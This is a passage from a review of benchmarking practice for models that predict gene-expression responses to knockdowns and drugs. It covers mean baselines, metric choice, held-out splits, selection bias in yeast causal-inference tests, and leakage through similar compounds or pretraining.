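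The foundation models had also learned useful information about genes. When Csendes and colleagues gave scGPT's numerical descriptions of the genes to a random forest, the random forest beat both scGPT and the mean baseline on all four datasets. On K562 it scored 0.421, against 0.327 for scGPT. The weak point appears to be fine-tuning, since a large network must learn how a gene's description relates to its effect from only the few hundred interventions in a typical screen.

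Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) reached a similar result in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They tested GEARS, scGPT and three other foundation models on unseen knockdowns from the Adamson screen and both Replogle screens. They used a different score, the distance between predicted and measured expression over the 1,000 most active genes. None of the models consistently beat the mean or a small linear model.

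The linear model gives each measured gene ten numbers that summarise how its activity varies across the training knockdowns. To predict an untested knockdown, it uses a fitted matrix to convert the target gene's ten numbers into a response, so the target must be among the measured genes. This method assumes that genes with similar activity patterns also have similar effects when knocked down.

The same linear model consistently beat all other approaches when it used descriptions of the knockdowns from a different cell line, so that K562 data helped to predict RPE1 responses and vice versa. This is a good method when such data exist, but the interventions are no longer wholly unseen, because the model has information about the results of the same knockdowns in another cell line.

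Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues took the mean baseline from two earlier preprints, by Csendes and colleagues and by Kernfeld, Yang and colleagues (2024, *A systematic comparison of computational methods for expression forecasting*). They list both among several benchmarks in which deep models struggle to beat simple baselines. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also report a simple baseline that outperforms the best deep models.

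In *Systema*, another of these benchmarks, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) withheld a quarter of the interventions from each of ten datasets. They compared GEARS, scGPT and CPA with a baseline that predicts the average of all altered cells in the training data. For unseen single genes, the baseline had the highest correlation between predicted and measured changes from control cells across all genes in every dataset.

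These benchmarks all hold out whole genes, and none reports results for the same data split by cell. They show which models do well on unseen knockdowns, but not whether the ranking reverses between the two splits.

### Why the average response scores so well

Many interventions cause the same general changes. In the RPE1 screen, Viñas Torné and colleagues found 46 percent of altered cells in G1, an early phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25 percent of control cells. RPE1 cells tend to stop dividing when their chromosomes become unstable, and many different knockdowns cause this instability. Interventions also cause similar changes when a screen targets genes with related functions, as the Adamson screen does with genes that maintain one compartment of the cell.

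Suppose each response is the sum of a shared part and a specific part, and the two are uncorrelated across genes. If the shared part accounts for a share *s* of the variance across genes, then:

- the average response has a correlation of √*s* with each response
- any two responses have a correlation of *s* with each other

The training mean's scores of 0.711 on Adamson and 0.373 on K562 therefore imply shared parts of about 51 percent and 14 percent. Csendes and colleagues measured the correlation between pairs of responses directly and found medians of 0.662 on Adamson and 0.117 on K562, roughly as this simple model predicts. A predictor with no information about the altered gene can reach 0.7 on one dataset and less than 0.4 on another, much as drug potency alone produced high overall correlations in the cancer screens.

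Squared error favours predicting the average for a different reason, which is that most interventions change only a few genes strongly. Noise and false predictions across all the other genes can therefore add more to the error than those few strong changes do. *Needles in the Haystack*, a 2026 conference paper, identifies this as a main reason why benchmark results differ from what model developers report.

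In a made-up example, a knockdown changes 20 of 1,000 genes by one unit each, and the measurements contain noise with variance 0.04. The average response of other knockdowns shows none of these changes. A model predicts half of each change but also predicts false changes, typically of 0.15 units, in the other 980 genes.

| Predictor | Squared error, all genes | Squared error, 20 affected genes |
|---|---|---|
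| Average response | 0.060 | 1.04 |
| Model | 0.067 | 0.29 |

The average wins over all genes, even though the model is the only one that identifies what the knockdown does.

Squared error also rewards cautious predictions. Let the specific part of a response have variance 1, and let a model's prediction of it have a correlation of *r*. If the model multiplies its prediction, also of variance 1, by a factor *a*, its expected squared error is

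1 − 2*ar* + *a*²

The average response (*a* = 0) has an error of 1. With *r* = 0.3, a model that predicts changes of realistic size (*a* = 1) has an error of 1.4, which is worse than the average response. The best factor is *a* = *r*, which lowers the error to 0.91 by shrinking the predicted changes to 30% of realistic size. As *r* approaches zero, the best prediction for every intervention approaches the average response.

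Machine-learning researchers call it mode collapse when a trained model makes nearly the same prediction for every intervention. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues saw this when they tested models on pairs of activated genes. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT and two other foundation models did not vary across interventions, and those of GEARS and scFoundation varied much less than the measurements. Collapse minimizes expected squared error when a model has no useful information about how interventions differ, but the resulting prediction is useless to a biologist who wants to know which genes a knockdown will affect.

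### Did the tests hide real skill?

Csendes and colleagues partly blame the datasets. When responses are very similar, even a good model can beat the training mean only slightly. Their best model scored only 0.028 above the training mean on Adamson but 0.107 above it on the more varied K562 screen. However, limited variety cannot fully explain the foundation models' poor results, because they scored below the training mean on K562 as well.

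Viñas Torné and colleagues instead changed the reference point for measuring each response from control cells to the average of altered cells, which removes the shared part of the response. Every method then scored low on unseen single genes, but scGPT was marginally ahead. Predicting the average had ranked first when the same predictions on the same test genes were scored with control cells as the reference.

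The new reference puts the average at a disadvantage by design, because once researchers subtract that reference, the average predicts almost no change and its correlation is close to noise. The low scores matter more than scGPT's narrow lead. Beating the average on this score shows that a model has learned something specific to the intervention, but not that its predictions are more accurate overall.

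Viñas Torné and colleagues also tested whether each prediction was closer to the correct response than to the responses to other interventions. On average, models barely exceeded the score of the average response. scGPT did better on some groups of genes, especially those involved in making proteins. It could also partly separate knockdowns that cause severe chromosome instability from those that do not, with an AUROC of 0.73. scGPT therefore has some skill with broad categories, which the usual scores do not capture.

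A third proposal is to give more weight to the genes that an intervention affects. In *Diversity by Design* (2025), Mejia, Miller and colleagues use simulations and two real datasets to argue that unweighted error metrics and metrics based on changes from control cells both reward mode collapse, and they propose a weighted squared error. The same group then argued in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025) that the poor results of deep models came largely from the metrics. The 2026 version in *Nature Biotechnology* has a more cautious title, with "can outperform" in place of "do outperform".

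Weighted scores also have a weakness with knockdowns, because the target itself is usually one of the most affected genes. When Csendes and colleagues scored only the 20 most affected genes, scGPT beat the training mean. The target was often among those 20, and scGPT receives the target's identity as an input, so it can predict the drop in the target's activity without any knowledge of biology. scGPT's score fell after they removed the targets. The same problem could affect any score that concentrates on strongly changed genes, unless researchers exclude the target first.

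### Two rankings from one scaffold split

Drugs do not have this problem, because none of the measured genes is the target by construction. Bisht and Agarwal compared two weighted error scores on a DRUG-seq screen of 14,026 compounds in one leukaemia cell line, using scaffold splits and 12,995 genes per compound.

Their first score weighted each gene by the inverse of its variance, so genes that differed most between compounds counted least. The second was the official score of a prediction contest. It follows Mejia and colleagues and weights genes separately for each compound, giving more weight to genes whose activity under that compound stands out from their activity under the others. In the table, lower errors are better, and ranks are in brackets.

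| Model | Inverse-variance error | Contest error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network on chemical descriptors | 0.1113 (2) | 0.4977 (1) |
| Neural network with similarity information | 0.1123 (3) | 0.5008 (2) |
| Retrieval of similar compounds | 0.1166 (6) | 0.5105 (3) |
| Ridge on chemical descriptors | 0.1128 (4) | 0.5109 (4) |
| Ridge on fingerprint | 0.1100 (1) | 0.5126 (5) |
| Mean response | 0.1155 (5) | 0.5390 (6) |

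Ridge regression on the fingerprint is the best model by the first score but the worst of the models that use chemistry by the second. Its strong penalty pulls predictions towards the average, which helps on the first score because the most responsive genes count least there. Retrieval copies the measured responses of real compounds, including their large changes, and rises from last place on the first score to third on the second.

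The two rankings are nearly unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.2 between the columns. Bisht and Agarwal exaggerate when they describe the rankings as almost reversed, since only six of the 15 pairs of models change order, and four of those six involve the fingerprint regression.

The work began at a hackathon, and the neural networks' contest errors come from two folds instead of five. Still, the second-placed network had a consistently lower error than the fingerprint regression across 5,611 test compounds, with a difference of 0.012 (95 percent confidence interval 0.010 to 0.014).

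Even with new scaffolds, every model that used chemistry beat the mean response on the contest score, and all but retrieval beat it on the other score. In OpenProblems and Sci-Plex 3, by contrast, using chemistry made predictions worse. The larger screen may partly explain the difference, since it has 14,026 compounds and Sci-Plex 3 has 188. The gain was still modest, as the best network's contest error was only about 8 percent below that of the mean response.

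### Telling interventions apart

Wu, Nassar and colleagues (2024) designed a rank score in *PerturBench* to detect collapse. For each measured response, they calculate what fraction of the predictions for other interventions are at least as close to it as the prediction for the correct intervention. The score is this fraction averaged over all interventions. A perfect model scores 0 and random guessing scores 0.5.

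One of their baselines receives the cell line but no information about the drug. On Sci-Plex 3 they compared it with a linear model that adds a learned shift for each drug.

| Model | Root mean squared error | Cosine similarity | Rank score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell line only | 0.023 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Linear | 0.030 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

Cosine similarity measures whether the predicted and measured changes point in the same direction, and a higher value is better. The model that ignores the drug scores best on both ordinary measures. Its rank score is no better than chance, while the linear model's rank score shows that it clearly distinguishes between drugs.

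The rank score is also inadequate on its own, since the linear model has the larger errors. Wu and colleagues chose each model's settings by adding a tenth of the rank score to the root mean squared error, which penalises both large errors and poor ranking. Their test withheld combinations of drug and cell line, and each test drug appeared in training with the other two lines. The reversal therefore comes entirely from the metric, and the test doesn't measure how well the models predict the effects of new drugs.

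In *VCBench*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) withheld whole compounds and whole genes and tested nine models, including three simple baselines, with several scores. On Sci-Plex 3 compounds with new scaffolds, CPA and a baseline called Latent Additive correctly predicted whether an affected gene's expression would rise or fall about 81 percent of the time. However, their predicted responses were on average less than 30 percent of the measured size. Squared error favors this kind of shrinkage. Another baseline, Linear Additive, came closest to the right size but got the direction right only 49 percent of the time, no better than chance.

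Average error can improve while the more useful predictions, of which genes will change most, get worse. When Mao and colleagues chose test genes whose proteins were less similar to those in training, the mean squared error fell by about 10 percent, but the overlap between the 50 genes predicted to change most and the 50 that actually did fell by 23 percent. The error probably fell because the new test genes had smaller effects, which makes squared errors smaller whatever the model predicts.

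The training objective can also raise a model's ranking on one metric and lower it on another. Mao and colleagues trained a model called PRNet on one random split of compounds, first to minimise the squared error of individual cells and then to match the overall distribution of cells. Switching to the second objective raised the accuracy of predicted directions from 79.3 to 88.0 percent, but reduced the overlap of the top 50 genes from 14.4 to 4.4 percent. The direction score covers only genes that really changed, so it isn't affected by genes wrongly predicted to change. Those genes do reduce the overlap, because each takes a place in the top 50.

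No model came first in all four of the benchmark's task groups. On unseen compounds, Latent Additive, one of the baselines, had the best average rank over six scores. Someone choosing compounds for a follow-up experiment would need to know which genes change and in which direction, and the model with the best average rank may not be the best at predicting this.

### Newer models and easier tests

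OCCAM is the most recent model reported to beat simple baselines. Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, tested it on 611 knockdowns in a liver cell line. The model had not seen these knockdowns in that line during training, but it had seen each one in at least one other line. It predicted the pattern of changes better than four retrained competitors and than copying the knockdown's measured effect from the other lines.

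That baseline is the right one for the task, and beating it is an achievement. But the task is still a form of gap-filling, because OCCAM had earlier results for every knockdown. On average, its predictions also agreed with the measured changes better than a repeat measurement did, which is possible because the repeat, like the second version of the cancer drug screen, contained its own noise.

In 2025 Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that every deep model they tested on gene pairs from the Norman screen did worse than adding the two single-gene effects. Bendidi and colleagues report that OCCAM beat that sum on 111 pairs from the same screen, both in the pattern of changes and in expression error. OCCAM's training data included each of these genes perturbed alone, so only the combinations were new.

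In cell lines the predictor had not been trained on, OCCAM distinguished between knockdowns better than the other models and baselines, but its predictions of expression levels remained poor. OCCAM led on all these tasks, but that doesn't show how it would rank on genes whose knockdown it had never seen in any cell line.

*AmbiModBench* (2026) addresses that case by withholding target genes within a single cell context and scoring only the part of the response that goes beyond the shared response. The test genes' results are not used to fit the model, choose settings or process the gene descriptors. Its datasets include 1,089 knockdowns in RPE1 cells, 218 of them for testing, and 490 in K562 cells.

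Researchers still disagree about whether foundation models have real skill at predicting the effects of unseen knockdowns. The 2026 review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that simple linear baselines have won many benchmarks, but newer metrics sometimes favour foundation models. It concludes that "the jury is still out" and recommends choosing metrics to suit the intended application.

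## Does it matter which interventions are held out?

Which of two models performs better can depend on which interventions are tested, even when neither model has seen any of them in training. One reason is that laboratories tend to test the interventions they expect to have an effect, which favours models that make their mistakes on the untested ones. Another is that a new drug may closely resemble several drugs in the training data, so predicting its effect is little harder than predicting the effect of one of those drugs.

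### Testing causal models on yeast knockouts

Long and colleagues expect causal models to work better for gene knockouts than for drugs. An important test of this idea uses a yeast dataset that Kemmeren and colleagues published in 2014. They deleted 1,479 genes, one per strain, and measured the activity of 6,170 genes in every strain and in unaltered ("wild-type") yeast. Statisticians have since used the data to check whether a method can predict which genes respond to a deletion that was not in its training data.

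One such method is invariant causal prediction (ICP). It assumes that an intervention that does not act on a gene leaves the gene's relation to its direct causes unchanged. *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation* (Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with three variables. Each unit of X2 raises Y by one unit, and each unit of Y raises X1 by two. There are two environments, such as wild-type yeast and yeast with deletions, and the random variation in X1 and X2 has twice the standard deviation in the second. ICP regresses Y on every possible set of causes in each environment.

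| Candidate causes of Y | Coefficients, environment 1 | Coefficients, environment 2 | Unexplained variance, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 and 5 |
| X1 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.22 and 0.83 |
| X2 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.20 and 0.50 |

Only X2 gives the same coefficient and the same unexplained variance in both environments, so ICP identifies X2 as the cause. An ordinary regression would also use X1, because X1 is an effect of Y and so helps predict it. In both environments X1 alone predicts Y better than X2 alone, even though deleting X1 would not change Y.

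In real data, several sets of genes may pass this check, and ICP reports only the genes that all the passing sets share. If its assumptions hold, the reported genes are all direct causes with a probability the user chooses, such as 99 percent. Because this rule is cautious, ICP often reports nothing. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) proposes a method that gives each set a probability instead, partly because the passing sets often have no gene in common.

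Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, introduced ICP and tested it on the yeast data. They divided the deletions into three blocks, trained on two blocks and 160 wild-type samples, and made predictions for the third. They counted a prediction as correct if the deletion moved the responding gene into the lowest or highest 1 percent of its wild-type values, which happened for about 9.2 percent of all pairs. Eight of ICP's predictions could be checked against a deletion in the data, and six were correct. None of the four alternative rankings, two of them based on simple correlation, had more than two correct pairs among its top eight.

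ICP's success rate depended on its settings. When Peters and colleagues relaxed the requirement for how well a model must fit, ICP made 21 predictions and got nine right, which is still far above chance.

Meinshausen and colleagues used five blocks and a much stricter standard. A deletion had a "strong intervention effect" only if the values of both the deleted gene and the responding gene fell outside their ranges across all the other samples. About 0.1 percent of pairs met this standard. Seven of ICP's first 20 predictions were correct, including the first four, whereas 25 random guesses would include 0.03 correct ones on average.

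The method looks very different under the two standards. Six correct predictions out of eight is about eight times the chance rate, while seven out of 20 under the stricter standard is about 300 times the chance rate. Meinshausen and colleagues warn that the result of an earlier yeast validation depended heavily on how a correct prediction was defined.

### Which predictions could be checked

Both studies kept the test deletions out of training. A problem remains because Kemmeren and colleagues deleted "putative regulators", genes they already believed to control others, rather than a random sample of genes. The 6,170 genes form about 38 million ordered pairs of a possible cause and a possible effect, but we can check only about a quarter of these pairs against the data, those whose possible cause was deleted.

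Long and Ha (2021), in *Sample Selection Bias in Evaluation of Prediction Performance of Causal Models*, argue that this choice favoured the causal methods. Suppose a regulator A controls an ordinary gene B, and a method that cannot tell which is the cause predicts both that A affects B and that B affects A. The laboratory has deleted A but not B, so the test scores only the correct prediction.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Two methods make 20 predictions each. Method P finds closely linked pairs but cannot tell cause from effect. Method Q usually gets the direction right but sometimes links two regulators that only respond to the same third gene.

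| | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions (supposed cause deleted) | 10 | 14 |
| Wrong predictions, supposed cause never deleted | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong predictions, supposed cause deleted | 0 | 6 |
| Accuracy over all predictions | 50% | 70% |
| Accuracy over predictions with a score | 100% | 70% |

Q is the better method, but P gets the perfect score because the data cannot expose any of its mistakes.

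Long and Ha looked for this pattern in the real predictions. They trained on 262 wild-type samples and two thirds of the deletions at a time. They counted an effect if the responding gene left its wild-type range, which happened in about 6 percent of the pairs. They compared ICP with the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets most coefficients to zero, and with a second causal method, the Causal Dantzig.

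The Causal Dantzig measures how strongly the genes vary together in each of the two environments, then subtracts one set of values from the other. This cancels unmeasured influences that are the same in both environments. In the example with X1 and X2, it correctly gives X1 a coefficient of 0 and X2 a coefficient of 1.

The causal methods again did well on their top predictions. ICP's top five were all correct, and so were four of the Causal Dantzig's top five. But further down the list, ICP did worse than the lasso even on this scoring set.

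Eight of ICP's top ten checkable predictions were correct, but the data included the reverse deletion for only one of the ten pairs. For seven of the eight correct pairs, ICP also ranked the reverse prediction in its top 800 out of about 38 million. In two cases, it ranked the reverse above the prediction that was checked.

Long and Ha consider two explanations. The genes in each pair might affect each other, in which case both predictions would be right. Or ICP might have been unable to determine the direction of the effect, and the choice of deletions hid its mistakes. They prefer the second explanation because ICP is not generally reliable when the target gene is part of a feedback loop.

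Another possible explanation is that the paired genes are close together. In seven of the eight correct pairs, the two genes are neighbours on the chromosome, judging by their systematic names, which encode position. Deleting a gene can also remove part of an overlapping neighbour or disturb its activity. Deleting the neighbour might then affect the first gene too, but neither effect would show that one gene regulates the other.

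### A fairer scoring set

To remove the imbalance, Long and Ha scored only pairs in which Kemmeren and colleagues had deleted both genes. This leaves 1,479 × 1,478 = 2,185,962 pairs, each with its reverse also in the set, so a method that predicts both directions is scored on both.

All the methods did much worse on this set. ICP fell to last place, and the Causal Dantzig's advantage over the lasso consisted of three correct predictions. The methods, training data and predictions were the same as before, so the scoring set alone changed ICP's place among the top predictions.

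The results on the balanced set do not show that selection caused the whole decline, because the set leaves out every effect of a regulator on an ordinary gene. Those effects include most of ICP's best predictions, some of which may be genuine. The set also contains only putative regulators, so it does not represent yeast genes in general. But it is the fairer test of whether a method can tell cause from effect, and the results on it do not suggest that causal methods have a clear advantage on knockouts. *Causal Learning via Manifold Regularization* applies the same principle on a smaller scale, by scoring methods within a sample of 50 genes that were all deleted.

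Long and Ha also simulated data of about the same size, with 6,400 possible causes, 300 wild-type samples and 1,600 knockouts. They knew every true cause in these data, so selection could not distort the scores. Their control was a shuffled lasso, which keeps the four genes the lasso selects but assigns their coefficients at random. The table gives the share of simulations in which a method's top-ranked gene was the target's one true cause. The ranges cover five networks, from sparse to dense.

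| Simulated target gene | Lasso | Shuffled lasso | Causal Dantzig | ICP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause easy to find by correlation | 1.00 | 0.25–0.32 | 0.70–0.85 | 0.27–0.34 |
| Effect much more strongly correlated than cause | 0 | 0.19–0.34 | 0.35–0.46 | 0.19–0.34 |

Statisticians designed causal methods for the situation in the second row, and both beat the lasso there. Only the Causal Dantzig beat the shuffled version, and it did worse than shuffling when the target had two causes instead of one.

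ICP usually had too little information to name a cause, and in those cases Long and Ha gave it the shuffled lasso's ranking. Its scores in the simulation therefore mostly reflect how rarely it names a cause with this amount of data, and they don't measure how often it is right when it does.

### Scoring only strong effects

Researchers can introduce a similar bias after the experiment by keeping only the interventions that had an effect. Suppose a laboratory knocks out ten new genes. Two knockouts lower an outcome by 4 units, and the other eight leave it unchanged. Model A predicts a drop of 3 for every knockout. Model B predicts a drop of 2 for the two effective knockouts and no change for the rest.

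| Knockouts in the test | Mean squared error, A | Mean squared error, B |
|---|---|---|
| The two with strong effects | 1 | 4 |
| All ten | 7.4 | 0.8 |

A scores better on the strong effects even though it makes the same prediction for every gene. A biologist who used A to choose genes for further study would be choosing at random. The restricted test never penalises a model for a false alarm, because every intervention in it has an effect.

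A comparison can also be unrepresentative if the variable to predict is chosen based on its measured values. *Causal Regularization* (2022) compares a new method with the Causal Dantzig on the yeast data. Both methods predict the gene whose average activity shifted most between wild-type and deletion strains. The new method had the lower error in all 25 folds, but all the folds concern one unusual gene that was selected partly using the test data, so we can't conclude from them which method is better for a typical gene.

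A threshold for strong effects causes less trouble if weaker effects remain in the test as negatives, as they do in the ICP studies. The threshold then changes which effects a method has to find, but it doesn't hide false alarms. *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022) counts the strongest 1 percent of possible effects as real. Peters and colleagues count about 9 percent, and Meinshausen and colleagues about 0.1 percent. A method that finds moderate effects well could score well under the loosest standard and poorly under the strictest, where its correct predictions would count as errors.

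### When a new drug is almost a repeat

Even a test that holds out randomly chosen drugs may be too easy. Drugs often belong to families that share a scaffold, a protein target or a mechanism. A company that has found one drug against a protein usually makes many variants, and its competitors make more. If a screen includes six such drugs and the test holds out one, a model can learn much of what that drug does from the other five.

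The earlier example of models M and F extends to families of drugs. Suppose intervention effects still have variance 4 and noise has variance 1, but drugs in the same family share 3 of the 4 units of effect variance. Model G predicts that a new drug will act like the average of its relatives in the training set, where it has five relatives, each measured four times. Model F uses a descriptor that explains half the effect variance, both in families seen in training and in new ones.

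| Test drug | Expected squared error, G | Expected squared error, F |
|---|---|---|
| New drug, known family | 2.25 | 3 |
| New drug, new family | 5 | 3 |

For a known family, G's error comes from the drug's own deviation (1), the noise (1) and a slight inaccuracy in the family average (0.25). For a new family, G can use only the overall mean. G therefore does better when the test leaves out one drug at a time and worse when it leaves out whole families. This is the same reversal as between M and F, with families in place of drugs.

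Relatives clearly help in real screens, as Heo found for EGFR drugs and Sidorov and colleagues for imatinib.

*Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction* directly measures how close relatives of the test items in the training set affect scores. It tests four models that predict whether an enzyme acts on a small molecule. One type of split only requires the test enzymes or molecules to be absent from training, while a stricter type also keeps similar ones on the same side of the split. The scores are AUROCs, for which 0.5 is chance.

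| Test | ESP | ProSmith | FusionESP | OmniESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New enzymes | 0.937 | 0.957 | 0.968 | 0.946 |
| New enzymes, similar ones kept together | 0.887 | 0.889 | 0.912 | 0.876 |
| New molecules | 0.565 | 0.792 | 0.724 | 0.587 |
| New molecules, similar ones kept together | 0.548 | 0.555 | 0.550 | 0.561 |

ProSmith outperforms ESP and OmniESI on new molecules when similar molecules remain in the training set. When the split removes those too, ProSmith's score falls almost to chance and its lead disappears. All four models, however, remain useful for enzymes unlike those in training.

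Some researchers state this limit explicitly. In *DECANT*, Qi, Teng and colleagues (2026) trained a model of drug responses on 148 of the 188 compounds in Sci-Plex 3, tuned it on 20 and tested it on the last 20. They note that the training set may include chemical relatives of the test compounds and drugs with the same mechanism. Their model had the best overall results for new compounds of the kinds already in the screen, but they do not claim it would also be best for new scaffolds or mechanisms.

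### Ways to separate similar interventions

The simplest remedy for drugs is the scaffold split from the previous section, which uses all the data. But scaffolds that differ by a single atom count as different, so nearly identical molecules can still be divided between the training and test sets. Drugs with unrelated scaffolds can also act on the same protein, and for those drugs a split by target or mechanism would be stricter.

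A cluster split is instead based on similarity. In *Benchmarking drug–drug interaction prediction methods*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) link every pair of drugs whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Drugs linked directly or through other drugs form a cluster, and each cluster is placed entirely in either the known or the new set. No new drug can then be more similar to a known drug than the threshold, so lowering the threshold makes the test harder.

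The weakness of this method is chaining. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three stay together, even if A and C have little in common. At a low threshold, one long chain may include most of the drugs, which makes a balanced split impossible.

DataSAIL tries to split data so that the training and test sets are as dissimilar as possible. In *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025) prove that this optimisation problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. Their program finds an approximate solution by grouping similar items and then assigning the groups with integer linear programming, a standard optimisation technique. In an *Addendum* (2026), they note that many of their benchmark datasets already came with published splits.

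A split by date puts older drugs in the training set and newer ones in the test set. This imitates real use, where some new drugs are close variants of old ones and others are not. It needs reliable dates, though, and repeating the test with different cut-off dates doesn't give independent results, because every repeat draws on the same history.

Shen and colleagues compared eight strategies for predicting drug–drug interactions, the effects that two drugs have on each other in the same patient. The common databases do not record when each drug was approved, so the researchers collected approximate dates for some drugs and measured how closely each strategy reproduced a split by approval date.

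| Strategy | Keeps all data | Adjustable difference | Agreement with approval dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of drugs | Yes | No | Low |
| Drug frequency | Yes | No | Low |
| Drug usage | Yes | No | Low |
| Scaffold | Yes | No | Low |
| LoHi | No | No | Medium |
| SPECTRA | No | Yes | Low |
| DataSAIL | Yes | No | Medium |
| Similarity cluster | Yes | Yes | High |

LoHi provides separate splits for two stages of drug discovery, finding new active molecules and improving known ones. SPECTRA produces a series of splits with less and less overlap between training and test data and plots a model's performance across them. Both discard some data to separate the two sets, which is a serious drawback when each measurement is expensive.

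The high rating for cluster splits is not fully independent evidence, because Shen and colleagues designed their cluster split around the observation that drugs from the same period tend to be chemically similar, then checked it against approval dates from the same database. A check on another collection of drugs would be more convincing. The low rating for scaffold splits is still a useful warning that a split can separate drugs strictly by chemistry without resembling the way new drugs arrive.

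### Two kinds of new drug, two rankings

Shen and colleagues tested ten models, and the best one depended on how they chose the new drugs. EmerGNN, a neural network that uses molecular fingerprints and a network of biomedical facts, performed best when the new drugs were chosen at random. With the cluster split, the best models were TextDDI and DDI-GPT, which use language models to process written descriptions of the drugs. In both tests, the interaction training data included none of the new drugs, so this reversal depends only on how much the new drugs differ from the known ones.

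The results for nine types of interaction show the same change. The table gives four of the nine, for pairs of a known drug and a new one. Higher scores are better.

| Interaction type | EmerGNN, random drugs | DDI-GPT, random drugs | EmerGNN, cluster split | DDI-GPT, cluster split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 96.7 | 92.4 | 24.1 | 72.4 |
| 24 | 59.1 | 54.4 | 35.1 | 58.3 |
| 1 | 83.3 | 66.7 | 55.7 | 61.4 |
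| 18 | 75.0 | 65.0 | 35.0 | 53.3 |

EmerGNN beat DDI-GPT on six of the nine types when the held-out drugs were chosen at random, but on none when they were chosen by cluster. Shen and colleagues attribute this difference to the pharmacological knowledge in the text, such as which receptors a drug binds. That knowledge also applies to chemically unfamiliar drugs.

Another explanation is that the language models' training text contained some of the answers. The "new" drugs in this benchmark are existing drugs with recorded interactions, which that text may describe. A cluster split removes similar drugs from the interaction data but doesn't change the text a language model was trained on. Testing on drugs that came onto the market after that text was collected would help separate the two explanations.

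### Exposure through pretraining

The same problem arises with models of gene knockdowns. If researchers pretrain a model on other knockdown screens, those screens can include results for test genes that are absent from the fine-tuning data.

In *VCLMU*, Miao, Dehghani Amirabad and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on about 200,000 averaged profiles from public screens with more than 10 million cells. They then fine-tuned it separately on six datasets, each time withholding a quarter of the altered genes. They acknowledge in an appendix that the withheld genes may still appear in the pretraining data, in another dataset or cell type.

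Such overlap is probably common, because the pretraining data include screens that cover most of the genome. Miao and colleagues' model identified the 20 most affected genes better than the alternatives on all six datasets. But GEARS and CPA trained only on the fine-tuning data, and scGPT's pretraining did not include knockdown results. Part of the lead may therefore come from having more information about the test genes, and the published comparison cannot show how much.

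Researchers could repeat the pretraining without any results for the test genes and measure how much the score falls. They could also add a baseline that copies each test gene's average response from the pretraining data, as Bendidi and colleagues did for OCCAM. If the large model barely beats that baseline, it has mainly learned to reproduce earlier results.

Pretraining data can include a held-out intervention if earlier results for it would also be available when the model is used. If a laboratory wants to predict a knockdown's effect in a new cell type, and public screens already include that knockdown in other cell types, the model should use those results. Genome-wide screens are making this the usual situation for human genes. A test with pretraining exposure then matches the intended use, provided the competing models have access to the same information. A newly synthesised compound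 has no earlier results, so a test for that use must keep results for the held-out compounds out of all training data, including pretraining.

### Tests that are harder than the intended use

The opposite mistake is to make the test stricter than the task. A chemist improving a known drug will mostly ask about close variants of it. Holding out whole scaffolds or mechanisms removes training data that the chemist would have, and may lead to choosing the wrong model.

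In the family example, suppose 80 percent of the drugs that a company will test belong to known families. G's expected error is then 0.8 × 2.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.8, slightly lower than F's 3, but F would look better in a test that leaves out whole families. The two models have equal expected error when about 73 percent of the drugs belong to known families. Since the company knows which drugs have relatives in the data, it could also use G for those and F for the rest, with an expected error of 2.4. Researchers would miss this option with either a random choice of drugs or a split by family unless they reported the two groups separately.

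A test can also be too hard to be useful for ranking models. In the enzyme study, the four models scored between 0.548 and 0.561 on dissimilar new molecules. These scores are so close to chance that OmniESI's lead of 0.006 is no reason to choose it, and none of the four models is ready for this task.

Strict splits can also hold out every drug that acts on a particular protein. The training data may then not show what a change in that protein does, as in the earlier network of three proteins. However, a realistic training set would usually include at least one such drug.

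### Measuring how different the interventions are

Researchers can check how well a test matches its purpose by measuring how similar each test intervention is to the closest one in training, then doing the same for the interventions for which they will need predictions. If the two distributions of similarities are about the same, the test is about as hard as the intended use, at least by that measure.

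Researchers often measure how similar two drugs are by the Tanimoto similarity of their fingerprints, which is the number of chemical fragments that both molecules contain divided by the number that at least one contains. For genes, they might compare functions, protein sequences or activity patterns. Shen and colleagues summarise a whole split by the highest similarity between any known and any new drug. This guarantees that no pair is more similar than that value, but it can give a misleading picture of the split, since a single close pair raises the value even if all the other new drugs are very different from the known ones.

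Reporting errors by level of similarity is more informative. For example, a hypothetical test might contain 50 new drugs, most of them similar to training drugs, while the intended use involves mainly dissimilar ones.

| Similarity to nearest training drug | Share of test | Share of intended use | Error, model A | Error, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 20% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Medium | 20% | 30% | 3.0 | 2.8 |
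| Low | 10% | 50% | 5.0 | 3.2 |

A has the lower average error on the test (2.15 against 2.63), but B has the lower error if the researchers weight the rows by the intended use (2.94 against 3.70). They can discover this without a new experiment if they know the similarity of each test drug and have a reasonable idea of what the model is for.

Reweighting cannot add information to the test. Only five of the 50 test drugs are in the bottom row, but they now carry half the weight, so by the usual formula for weighted averages, the 50 drugs give about as much information as 17 equally weighted ones. If the intended drugs are even less similar to the training data than those five, no weighting of this test will give the prediction error for them.

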